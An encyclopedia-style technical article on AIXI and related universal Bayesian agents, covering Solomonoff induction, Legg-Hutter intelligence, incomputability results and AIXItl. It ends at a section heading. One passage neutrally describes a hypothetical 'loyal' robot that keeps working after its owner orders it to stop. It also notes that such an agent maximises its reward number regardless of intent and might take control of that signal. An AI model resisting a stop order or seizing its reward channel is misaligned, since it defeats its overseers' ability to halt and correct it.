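# AIXI and other universal Bayesian agents: general capability and fixed goals

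## Agents, environments and a prior over all programs

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The agent begins with no information about its surroundings. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how those surroundings work, gives shorter programs more weight, and at each step takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the weighted mixture of all the hypotheses. No algorithm can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so it cannot be built. Researchers study it as the limiting case of an agent that can learn without special knowledge of its task.

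*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) motivates the definition of AIXI by supposing that computing power is unlimited. Perfect chess would then be trivial, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would still be hard, because nobody has stated those problems precisely enough for a computer to search for the answer. Hutter proposes AIXI as a precise statement of such problems. It combines two older theories: sequential decision theory, which gives the best way to act when the probabilities are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which supplies probabilities when they are not.

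### The cycle of action and reward

In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions move motors and send data over a network, and its observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a predefined goal, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

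The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that maps each possible history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. Since the policy determines everything the agent does, the literature mostly uses "agent" and "policy" interchangeably. The environment maps a history and an action to probabilities for the next observation and reward. Both rules use the whole history because the setting is so general. The agent may see only part of what is going on, the same situation may never recur, and some actions may lead into traps that no later action can undo.

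The value of a policy at a given history is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on if it follows the policy. That total can be infinite if the cycles never end, so the definition also needs a horizon. Hutter mostly gives the agent a finite lifetime. Leike uses a discount function, which gives later rewards less weight. If each reward has 99 per cent of the weight of the one before it, rewards from 459 cycles ahead onward carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight, and the agent's effective horizon is a few hundred cycles. The choice of horizon affects behaviour. *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a set of course slides by Hutter, gives the example of a chess player who plays badly by taking the best immediate gain at every move.

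An agent that knows its environment can calculate the best policy. For each action, it averages over what the environment might return, assuming it takes the best action at every later step up to the horizon. If the actions, percepts and lifetime are all finite, so is the number of possible behaviours. The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know its environment, and it then needs a list of candidate environments.

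### Why every computable environment is a program

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on a tape of unlimited length. Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal Turing machine can do the job of any other if its input begins with a suitable description of that machine. For every machine T, there is a string p such that, for every input x, the universal machine U gives the same output on p followed by x as T gives on x. The string p is a program, and U acts as the interpreter that runs it.

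If a mechanical procedure can compute an environment's next percept, or its probability, from the history and the latest action, that procedure is a Turing machine, and U can run it from a program. The set of all finite strings of 0s and 1s therefore includes a program for every computable environment, along with many strings that compute nothing of interest. Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share a pair of tapes, each reading what the other writes.

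The restriction to computable environments rules out very little. It allows for chance, because although no program can predict the flips of a fair coin, a very short one can assign heads a probability of one half. Leike notes that quantum mechanics and general relativity, as physicists currently formulate them, are computable, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. He knows of no evidence that the physical universe is incomputable, though none of this proves that it is computable.

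### Simplicity measured in bits

There are infinitely many candidates, so the agent cannot give them all the same weight. Solomonoff's approach gives more weight to simpler ones, which requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal machine print x and stop.

A short program can produce a million alternating bits (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on) by printing "01" half a million times. The results of a million coin flips, however, are very unlikely to have a description much shorter than the flips. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits, and each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a program that saves more than c bits. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) works out the case c = 4, where over 90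 per cent of strings cannot be compressed by more than 4 bits. With c = 20, the chance that a million flips have a description at least 21 bits shorter than the flips is below one in a million.

A string can look random and still have low complexity. A forecaster who went by frequencies would give each possible next decimal digit of π a one in ten chance, but the digits have low complexity because a short program can print them.

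No algorithm can compute K. A search can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs that print a string, but there is no general way to tell when it has found the shortest, because a shorter program that is still running may eventually print the string too.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

Bayesian reasoning needs a set of hypotheses and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a starting weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) notes that "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" are equivalent in this setting, since each assigns probabilities to the next observation given the earlier ones. Bayes' rule specifies how to update the weights but not which prior to start from, and Solomonoff supplied one.

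The prior covers all programs and treats each one as a hypothesis about the data. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights sum to at most 1 if the machine's programming language allows no complete program to be a prefix of another. As data arrive, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights. Its prediction for the next symbol is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

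An example with invented lengths shows how the weights change. If "fair coin" takes 8 bits and "always 1" takes 10, the fair coin starts with four times the weight. Each observed 1 halves the fair coin's weight relative to that of "always 1". After two 1s the weights are equal, and after twelve "always 1" has 1,024 times the weight. A third hypothesis, "1 for the first hundred symbols, then 0", takes 20 bits. It fits the first hundred observations exactly as well as "always 1" does, so until then their relative weight stays at the prior odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of "always 1". The scheme keeps every explanation that fits, a principle that goes back to Epicurus, and gives more weight to the simpler ones, which is Ockham's razor.

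Solomonoff's own definition looks different. It defines the probability of a string as the chance that a universal machine's output begins with that string when the machine is fed fair coin flips instead of a program. The flips produce a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), which is where the weights come from. Leike describes the equivalent mixture, in which each hypothesis has a weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two constructions yield exactly the same class of priors. Some programs eventually stop producing output, so the probabilities can add up to slightly less than 1, which Hutter regards as a correctable defect.

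### How much a simple hypothesis can gain over the mixture

Write M(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to a sequence of data x, and P(x) for the probability that some particular hypothesis of complexity K gives it. Then, for every x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) · P(x).

This is the dominance inequality. It holds because M(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, and the hypothesis in question contributes at least 2^(−K) · P(x).

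The inequality is easier to interpret in terms of log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened loses −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Losses over a sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole sequence. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) takes logarithms of the inequality to show that the mixture's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most K bits.

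So a 100-bit hypothesis can beat the mixture by at most 100 bits in total, however long the sequence runs. Over a million observations, that averages at most a ten-thousandth of a bit each. This holds even if the hypothesis is false and nobody has thought of it. If the hypothesis is true, the mixture's predictions also converge to the true probabilities, which is Solomonoff's central result. When the data follow a fixed computable sequence, Leike bounds the number of wrong predictions at about 1.4 times the length of any program that generates it, so a 100-bit program implies fewer than 140 mistakes in total.

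The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. A simple rule can hold for a very long stretch and then change, and the mixture may make errors at the change, however late it comes. Leike notes that on a computable sequence, the probability the mixture assigns to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function, even though the total number of errors is small.

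### Changing the machine

The length of a program depends on the language, so all of this depends on the choice of universal machine. A universal machine U can simulate another universal machine V using an interpreter, a program of some fixed length c. Putting the interpreter in front of any program for V makes it a program for U, so complexity on U is at most complexity on V plus c. The same c works for every hypothesis and every sequence, so switching machines shifts the bound on log loss by a constant that does not grow with the data.

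The constant can still be large. Suppose a hypothesis takes 100 bits on V and the interpreter takes 10,000. The guarantee on U is then an excess loss of at most 10,100 bits. That loss is negligible over a billion binary observations, but the guarantee is worthless over the first thousand, since guessing at even odds would lose only 1,000 bits. Young points out that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the bounds arbitrarily large. In the earlier example, if a machine had "1 for the first hundred symbols, then 0" as a basic instruction, that hypothesis could be shorter than "always 1". Hutter's slides describe the choice of machine as not mattering much, which is right for long-run prediction. Leike is more guarded and concludes that the constant rules out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines. This limitation applies in practice because any actual agent runs for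 only a finite time.

### How capable, and in whose service

The first question about an agent that plans with such a prior is how capable it is. The dominance inequality is about forecasting, where a wrong guess incurs some loss and the data keep coming regardless. An agent's actions, however, change which data it sees. In general it gets no evidence about what would have happened if it had acted differently, and one bad action can do irreversible harm. It is therefore not obvious how much of the predictor's guarantee applies to the agent.

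The second question concerns the agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. In Hutter's formalism, this goal comes from outside the agent. The formalism treats agent and environment almost symmetrically until it introduces the reward. Hutter explains the asymmetry by saying that humans will eventually be the environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Here, a loyal agent is one that keeps serving a final goal that comes from outside it.

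The contrasting term, "fully autonomous", comes from the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's paper *Fully autonomous AI* (2019). Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it picks its own manoeuvres without human guidance, though its purpose, to drive safely and efficiently to a destination, is fixed. Totschnig finds this use of the word oddly weak. Since Kant, philosophers have used "autonomy" to mean the capacity to give oneself the law, so Totschnig calls an agent fully autonomous if it can decide for itself what its final goal will be. On this definition, an agent with a predetermined and unchangeable goal is not autonomous, however resourcefully it pursues that goal. Whether a capable agent could come to change its final goal is disputed.

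Loyalty to a goal is also different from obedience to the person who set it. Suppose a robot's final goal is a fully stocked warehouse, and its owner orders it to stop halfway through the job. An obedient robot would stop, but a loyal one would stop only if that helped to keep the shelves full, and otherwise its loyalty would be a reason to carry on. Loyalty and obedience coincide when the goal is to do as the owner says, but someone has to specify that goal, and a reward signal may specify it badly. Leike's robot receives a number each cycle, and it maximises that number even if the supervisor intended it to represent good work.

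## AIXI: the agent that plans with every computable hypothesis

AIXI plans in the same way as an agent that knows its environment, except that it uses the weighted mixture of all programs where the informed agent would use the true environment. Hutter introduced it in 2000 and gave it a full treatment in a book in 2005. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line. The agent lives for m cycles and doesn't discount later rewards. In cycle k it takes the action

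aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The symbols after each underscore show what the operation ranges over, which is either actions a or percepts, each consisting of an observation o and a reward r. The last sum ranges over every program q that outputs exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when the universal machine U runs it on the actions a₁ to aₘ. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q).

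### Reading the equation from the inside out

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce one complete course of events, with an action and a percept for every cycle of the agent's life. The cycles before k are the actual history, and the rest are a possible future.

AIXI learns by eliminating every program that gets even one past percept wrong. The remaining programs predict different futures, and the combined weight of the programs that predict a given future measures how probable it is. These weights need rescaling to become probabilities, but the equation omits that step because dividing every option's value by the same number doesn't change which is largest.

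Although each program q is deterministic, AIXI can still model chance because, Hutter argues, a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. For example, a program can include a list of coin flips in its code. A list of n flips adds n bits to the program, which multiplies its weight by 2^(−n), the probability of getting those flips with a fair coin.

The total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life is to the left of this sum. The remaining operations are the informed agent's planning method. Each Σ averages over the possible percepts, and each max picks the best action given everything that has happened by that point. Chess programs similarly alternate between their own best move and the opponent's best reply, but AIXI uses an average over programs in place of the opponent's reply.

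The order of the maxima and averages matters. Suppose an agent can look at a hidden card in one cycle and bet on its colour in the next. If it had to fix both actions in advance, it would win half the time. In AIXI, the max for the second cycle comes after the average over what the first cycle reveals, so AIXI plans to look and then bet on the colour it sees, which wins every time.

The full calculation is a tree that branches at every action and every percept. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, ten cycles give about a million paths. The size of the tree is a practical problem, but no algorithm can compute the sum over programs exactly.

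Hutter also gives an equivalent form in which AIXI chooses a whole policy. A policy's score is the sum of its total future rewards against every program q that fits the history, with each total weighted by 2^(−ℓ(q)). AIXI follows the policy with the highest score.

### A world with two programs

In a small example of the equation, with invented program lengths, only two programs exist and the agent chooses L or R in each cycle. Under program A, which is 2 bits long, L gives a reward of 0.5 and R gives none. Under program B, which is 3 bits long, L gives a reward of 0.5 and R gives 1. The raw weights are 1/4 and 1/8, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3.

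An agent that always chooses L earns m/2 over m cycles. It never finds out which program is true, because both give the same prediction for L.

An agent that tries R first has the answer after one cycle. If A is true, it earns nothing in that cycle, goes back to L and finishes with (m−1)/2. If B is true, it stays with R and finishes with m. Its expected total is

(2/3) · (m−1)/2 + (1/3) · m = (2m−1)/3.

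With one cycle left, L has the higher expected reward, at 1/2 against 1/3 for R. With two cycles, trying R and staying with L both have an expected total of 1. With three, trying R gives 5/3 and staying with L gives 3/2, and the advantage of trying R grows with each additional cycle. AIXI therefore explores when its horizon exceeds two cycles. It tries R immediately because each cycle of L before the experiment adds 1/2 to the expected total but takes away 2/3.

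AIXI explores without a separate rule for exploration. It tries R because its plan for the second cycle depends on what the first cycle reveals, so the value of an action includes the value of the information it provides. Simpler learners often need an explicit rule. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientist Shane Legg and Hutter, describes one that keeps a table of past results and picks a random action 10 per cent of the time.

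How readily the agent explores depends on the weights. In this example, trying R is worthwhile when the number of remaining cycles exceeds the odds against B, which are 2 to 1. Each extra bit in B doubles those odds. If B were 12 bits long, the odds would be 1,024 to 1, and an agent with 1,000 cycles remaining would never try R, even if B were true. Other priors can suppress exploration far more.

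### Best on average, under its own prior

The table compares three policies over a lifetime of ten cycles.

| Policy | Total if A is true | Total if B is true | Average with weights 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always R | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Try R once, then take the better action | 4.5 | 10 | 6.33 |

AIXI follows the policy in the last row, even though always choosing L earns more if A is true. Its guarantee covers only the last column, where no policy has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with AIXI's own prior weights. This property is called Bayes-optimality, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as having it. Hutter compares it with the standard Bayesian solution for slot machines with unknown payout rates. Statisticians widely regard that solution as optimal because it maximises expected reward given the prior, though he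 adds that there are justified alternatives.

A choice can be the best one available and still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game played with twenty ten-dollar notes on a table. A questioner points to each note in turn and asks "Yes or No?", and the player gets the note by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has settled on "Yes", but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who gives that answer. A player who missed the pattern might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the intelligent answer, because they take intelligence to mean choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows.

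Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions, like Solomonoff's, converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment, but only for the actions the agent takes. An agent that always chooses L predicts every reward it receives perfectly but never learns the reward for R. Hutter points out that to choose well, an agent also needs accurate predictions for the actions it decides against, and the theorem doesn't guarantee those.

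No stronger guarantee could cover all computable environments, as Hutter shows with a pair of environments he calls HeavenHell. In one, choosing 0 as the first action brings the maximum reward forever and choosing 1 brings none. In the other, the consequences are reversed. Neither AIXI nor any other learner has evidence before it acts, so whichever action it chooses first, it gets no reward in one of the two environments.

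A second example, OnlyOne, has no trap. A lock accepts a single 20-bit code, and the agent's only feedback is whether each attempt worked. In whatever order the agent tries the codes, it will fail more than a million times if the right one comes last. Each extra bit doubles this worst case, while a forecaster's error bound grows only in proportion to the number of bits, because the forecaster sees the right answer after every mistake and the agent learns only that its attempt was wrong. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend on the complexity of the environment alone.

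Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average reward across environments than AIXI, but AIXI's is already the highest possible. The property is very weak, because every policy has it across the class of all computable environments, as Leike proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

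### When a learner catches up with an informed agent

Better guarantees are possible for restricted classes of environments. A policy is self-optimising for a class if, in every environment in the class, its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that if a self-optimising policy exists for a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy whose mixture covers that class is also self-optimising.

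The proof compares shortfalls, meaning the reward a policy loses relative to the informed agent. If some policy has a small shortfall in every environment, its weighted average shortfall is also small. The Bayes-optimal policy's average shortfall is no larger, because that policy has the highest average reward. In a single environment of weight w, its shortfall is at most 1/w times its average shortfall. So if the average per-cycle shortfall shrinks to zero as the lifetime grows, the per-cycle shortfall in each environment does too. For an environment of weight 2^(−20), the factor 1/w is about a million, which doesn't prevent convergence but allows it to be very slow.

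The two-program world meets the condition. Trying R once and then taking the better action loses at most 0.5 reward over a lifetime, which is negligible per cycle when the lifetime is long. HeavenHell doesn't meet it, because no policy is self-optimising there.

Hutter's main application is to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities for the next observation depend only on the latest observation and action. Hutter calls the process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, which rules out permanent traps. He shows that a self-optimising policy exists by describing a crude one that acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m cycles, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best policy for that estimate. Over a million cycles, the random phase takes about ten thousand, or 1 per cent. The average loss per cycle shrinks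 in proportion to m^(−1/3), and the Bayes-optimal policy achieves at least that rate if the class is finite. Elsewhere, Hutter identifies other classes that allow self-optimising policies, including slot-machine problems, classification tasks, repeated games and sequences of independent episodes.

The result for agents that discount requires the horizon to keep growing. The ratio of each reward's weight to the previous reward's weight must approach 1, as it does if the weight in cycle k is 1/k². The common scheme with a fixed ratio does not meet this condition. In the two-program world, an agent with a fixed ratio of 99 per cent tries R only if the odds against B are below 100 to 1. If B is seven bits longer than A, the odds are 128 to 1 and the agent chooses L. Choosing L brings no new evidence, so the agent faces the same odds and chooses L in every later cycle.

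These theorems apply to agents built for a particular class of environments. An agent whose mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes is self-optimising for them, but AIXI's mixture also contains every computable environment with traps. Hutter wrote in 2012 that "a variant is self-optimizing".

For AIXI itself, Hutter suggested a more forgiving standard that counts wrong decisions but ignores how much reward each one loses, so the wrong first move in HeavenHell counts as a single error. He claimed without proof that AIXI's rate of wrong decisions would fall to zero in every environment "of relevance". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related conjecture, that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, and gives an extreme prior as a counterexample. In 2012 Hutter reported "only weak and limited rigorous results" even when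 the agent's whole task is to predict a sequence, the part of the problem that Solomonoff had already solved.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula turns that sentence into a number for any policy π:

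Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This cap replaces a discount function. Legg and Hutter didn't want to fix a horizon, because for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. With the cap, each environment determines how its reward is spread over time.

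Simple environments get more weight for the same reason that 10 is the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers, but it continues with 58. An agent that assumes simple patterns will therefore tend to score well. The weight depends on an environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. For example, a very complex environment is still very easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

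In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter argue informally about how some familiar agents would rank. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and little elsewhere, so it ranks below the simple learner that keeps a table of past results. One test environment is a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle, while climbing gives nothing until the agent slides down and receives sixteen times as much. The simple learner considers only the next reward, so it rests except when it moves at random, while a learner that looks two steps ahead climbs. Longer memory and longer planning generally raise the score, and AIXI uses its whole history and plans to the end of its life.

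AIXI also has the highest possible Υ score, because it is defined as the agent that maximises Υ. Υ is the average in the last column of the earlier table, extended from two programs to all computable environments. Legg and Hutter say this is no coincidence, because they derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations.

AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence of its abilities. Anyone who accepts Υ as a measure of intelligence has to accept AIXI as the most intelligent agent, but whether Υ measures intelligence is disputed. Hutter wrote in 2003 that he firmly believed his ranking captured the intuitive meaning of intelligence. Leike calls Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) still places "Universal AI" at the end of a continuum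 that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence. The report is mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, and Hutter and Legg are among its authors.

Hutter has also asked how AIXI would acquire the abilities people associate with intelligence. Its equation includes planning, as alternating averages and maxima, and learning, as the elimination of programs, but it does not include logical reasoning. He conjectures that AIXI would reason logically if that helped it collect reward, and that it would be highly creative for the same reason.

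### A fixed instruction and a learned task

The goal in AIXI's equation is always to maximize the sum of future rewards. The equation doesn't describe chess, driving or any other task. The environment determines what earns reward, and AIXI has to learn this the way it learns everything else, by weighing programs against its history. In the two-program example, A and B differ only in the reward for R, so the agent is uncertain only about its task.

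Legg and Hutter chose to give the agent its goal through a reward signal after rejecting two alternatives. A designer could build the goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one goal. Or someone could explain the goal in words, but then the agent would have to understand language already. A reward signal avoids both problems, and people train animals this way. The animal's goal is, in a narrow sense, always the same, perhaps to get more treats, but in a broader sense it is whatever trick the trainer has decided to reward.

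One of their illustrations is a guessing game. In each cycle the organiser tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and switches. If the organiser instead pays for wrong guesses, the best guess with fair coins is zero or two, each of which is wrong three-quarters of the time. AIXI could learn to play either game from the payments alone, using the same equation.

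The same design can therefore be used for any task that a computable reward can express. Hutter shows how sequence prediction, strategic games, minimising an unknown function and learning from labelled examples all fit the model. The rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the agent can receive 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times.

The designer doesn't have to tell AIXI how to drive, but still has to arrange for it to be rewarded when it drives well. Hutter thinks that a fairly crude teacher would be enough, provided the reward generally favors good behavior, but that AIXI would need a teacher at first. A humanoid robot controlled by AIXI would start with essentially no knowledge of the world, and without guidance it would run out of battery.

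AIXI can change tasks, but its final goal is fixed. If a trainer stops rewarding chess and starts rewarding draughts, AIXI will eventually play draughts, because it played chess only for the reward. It always tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, and nothing it learns can alter that part of the equation, so it has no autonomy in Totschnig's sense. This goal doesn't depend on what produces the reward signal, which leaves open what AIXI would do if it could control the signal itself.

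## AIXItl: matching the best program of limited length and speed

AIXI's equation adds up the weights of all the programs that reproduce the agent's history. To compute that sum, a computer would have to determine which programs ever output the right percepts. It can run a program and wait, but a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may be about to print the next percept or may be stuck in a loop. Telling these cases apart is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

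Hutter therefore defined a computable agent, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each one at most t steps per cycle. He proved that AIXItl matches the best program within those limits, but only in a narrow sense of "best".

### Why no shortcut can compute AIXI

The halting problem prevents us from computing AIXI's actions by evaluating the sum in its definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that no other method can compute them either, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

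If some program computed AIXI's actions, an environment could run the same program. This environment gives no reward as long as the agent's actions match the program's, and the maximum reward forever after the first mismatch. It is computable, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture, and its weight never falls below w because it predicts every percept correctly. AIXI's actions always match the program's, so it receives no reward. Its predictions for its own actions converge to the truth, so the reward it expects from them falls towards zero. The reward it expects from a different action stays at least w, so AIXI must eventually choose one. This contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions, which proves that no such program exists.

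### Grades of incomputability

Logicians rank incomputable problems by difficulty using the arithmetical hierarchy, which is based on how often a question alternates between "there is" and "for all". "Does this program halt?" means "is there a step at which the program has stopped?" Running the program can confirm a yes but not a no. "Does this program halt on every input?" means "for all inputs, is there such a step?" This question is one level higher in the hierarchy, and running the program can confirm neither answer.

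The grade that matters most for AIXI is limit computability. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces guesses that converge to the right value, even if nothing indicates when they are close. The halting problem is limit computable, because a program can guess "no" and switch to "yes" if the program it is testing stops. The final guess is always right, but an observer who sees "no" can't tell whether it is final. Anything above this grade requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer can't approximate it.

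Their results for several agents are in the table below. The margin ε can be any positive number. The first entry in each cell is an upper limit on the difficulty.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU, which knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AINU, which knows an environment that a computer may only be able to approximate from below | Limit computable with a halting oracle; for some environments, not limit computable | Limit computable; for some environments, at least as hard as the halting problem |
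| AIXI | Limit computable with a halting oracle; for some universal machines, at least as hard as the halting problem | Limit computable; for some universal machines, at least as hard as the halting problem |
| Agents that seek knowledge in place of reward (finite horizon) | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| BayesExp, which adds phases of exploration to AIXI | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |

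The exact agents are harder to compute because actions can tie. Suppose actions L and R both have a value of exactly 0.6. A program's estimates for both approach 0.6, but if they keep overtaking each other, the program never settles on an action, even though either would do. Hutter wrote in 2003 that some algorithm's outputs eventually converge to AIXI's exact action, but the obvious algorithm can fail to converge when there is a tie.

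### The 2015 claim and the definition of value

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that AIXI is not limit computable. The abstract of their 2017 paper repeats the claim, but the paper's table gives a weaker result: exact AIXI is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, which is limit computable. The 2017 paper restates the earlier results using a new definition of value.

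Hutter's 2005 book used what Leike calls the iterative value, which takes the expected reward up to some last cycle m and then lets m grow without limit. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the worlds they describe end. The iterative value counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. The recursive value, which the 2017 paper uses, counts every reward the agent receives before the end.

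Leike illustrates the difference with a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends. The second gives a tiny reward, and the world continues forever without further reward. An agent that maximises expected reward should choose the first, but an agent with the iterative value chooses the second, because it ignores any history that ends.

Checking that a history continues forever adds another "for all" to the question, which makes the agent harder to compute. Leike shows that with the iterative value, AIXI can face problems beyond limit computability even when near-optimal actions are good enough. With the recursive value, his lower bound for AIXI is only the halting problem. So the evidence that exact AIXI is not limit computable is strongest for a definition that Leike rejects on the grounds that it doesn't maximise expected reward.

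### Near-optimal actions without a stopping point

Allowing a small error, ε, solves the problem of ties. Suppose a program keeps improving its estimate of each action's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and changes its choice only if another action's estimate is higher by more than ε. Once the estimates have nearly settled, each change raises the true value of the choice by almost ε. That value can't rise above 1, so the changes must stop, and the final choice is within ε of the best. Leike and Hutter's proof instead rounds the values to a grid, but it relies on the same tolerance.

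The estimates come from running all programs side by side. Each time a program reproduces the history, its weight is added to one running total and the rewards it predicts are added to another. An action's value is the second total divided by the first. This ratio can rise or fall, although both totals can only grow.

This is why the method has no usable stopping point. Suppose that after a trillion steps, the shortest program found so far that reproduces the history has 40 bits and favours L. A 30-bit program that favours R may still be running. If it eventually reproduces the history, it gets 1,024 times the weight of the 40-bit program, and the best action probably changes. The calculation so far doesn't show whether such a program exists.

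A better stopping rule can't fix this in general. Leike constructs a universal machine that gives a lot of weight to one environment, whose observations spell out a number n. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. Any agent within 1/9 of optimal takes the second action exactly when program n halts, so an algorithm for its choices would solve the halting problem. Hutter had already described the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

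In principle, a table of AIXI's actions for the first part of its life is a computable policy, and Leike proves that such policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's Legg-Hutter score. With a fixed discount ratio of 99 per cent, a table covering 459 cycles is enough to come within 0.01 of the maximum. Even with only two possible percepts per cycle, that table would need about 10^138 entries, and filling them in would require knowing AIXI's actions. A usable method has to find a good program without that knowledge.

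### From limited hypotheses to limited policies

Hutter asked whether some computable agent could do at least as well as every program within given limits on length and time. Ideally the agent would run within the same time limit, but he thought such an agent might not exist, so he settled for one that takes a fixed multiple of that limit.

His first version puts the limits on the hypotheses. It mixes only environments that programs of at most l bits can compute within t steps, and then plans with the full tree of actions and percepts. This takes about 2^l times as long as brute-force planning in a single known environment, and the agent is certain to beat only brute-force planners. That is a weak guarantee, because a chess player that searches every line of play until its time runs out plays very poorly.

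AIXItl puts the limits on policies instead. Its candidates are all the programs that read the history and output an action. They can store information between cycles, as any practical system would. Hutter had already described the idea in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, calling it a "best vote". In each cycle, the agent runs all the candidates and follows the one with the best output, rather than combining their outputs as a weighted majority would.

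The difficulty is deciding which output is best. The natural measure is the reward that the program can expect under AIXI's mixture, but nobody can compute that either. Hutter's solution is to have each program output a number along with its action, as an estimate of its own expected future reward. He calls this number the claimed reward. If programs could output any number they liked, the vote would go to whichever one printed the largest, so AIXItl accepts a program only if it has a proof that the program never overrates itself. In symbols, the program must satisfy

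wₖ ≤ Vₖ

for every cycle k and every possible history, where wₖ is its claim and Vₖ is the reward it can actually expect from there onward under the mixture. Claims may be too low. With nonnegative rewards, a claim of 0 is always valid.

### The algorithm

Hutter gives the algorithm in nine steps, which condense to four:

1. Go through every string of a chosen length, l_P bits, and check whether it is a proof, in some fixed formal system, that a program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
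2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for up to t steps. If a program doesn't finish in time, set its claim to 0 and its action to anything.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

The history includes the actions AIXItl took, which may differ from those a given program would have chosen. A program that loses the vote in one cycle can still win it later.

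The following example, with invented numbers, has four programs that all meet the length and time limits.

| Program | Expected reward | Claim | Proof of at most l_P bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| C | 9 | 9 | No |
| D | 9 | 0 | Yes |

AIXItl follows B. It discards C, whose claim is true but has no short enough proof. It keeps D as a candidate but never selects it, because D's output doesn't indicate how good it is.

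### What the theorem compares

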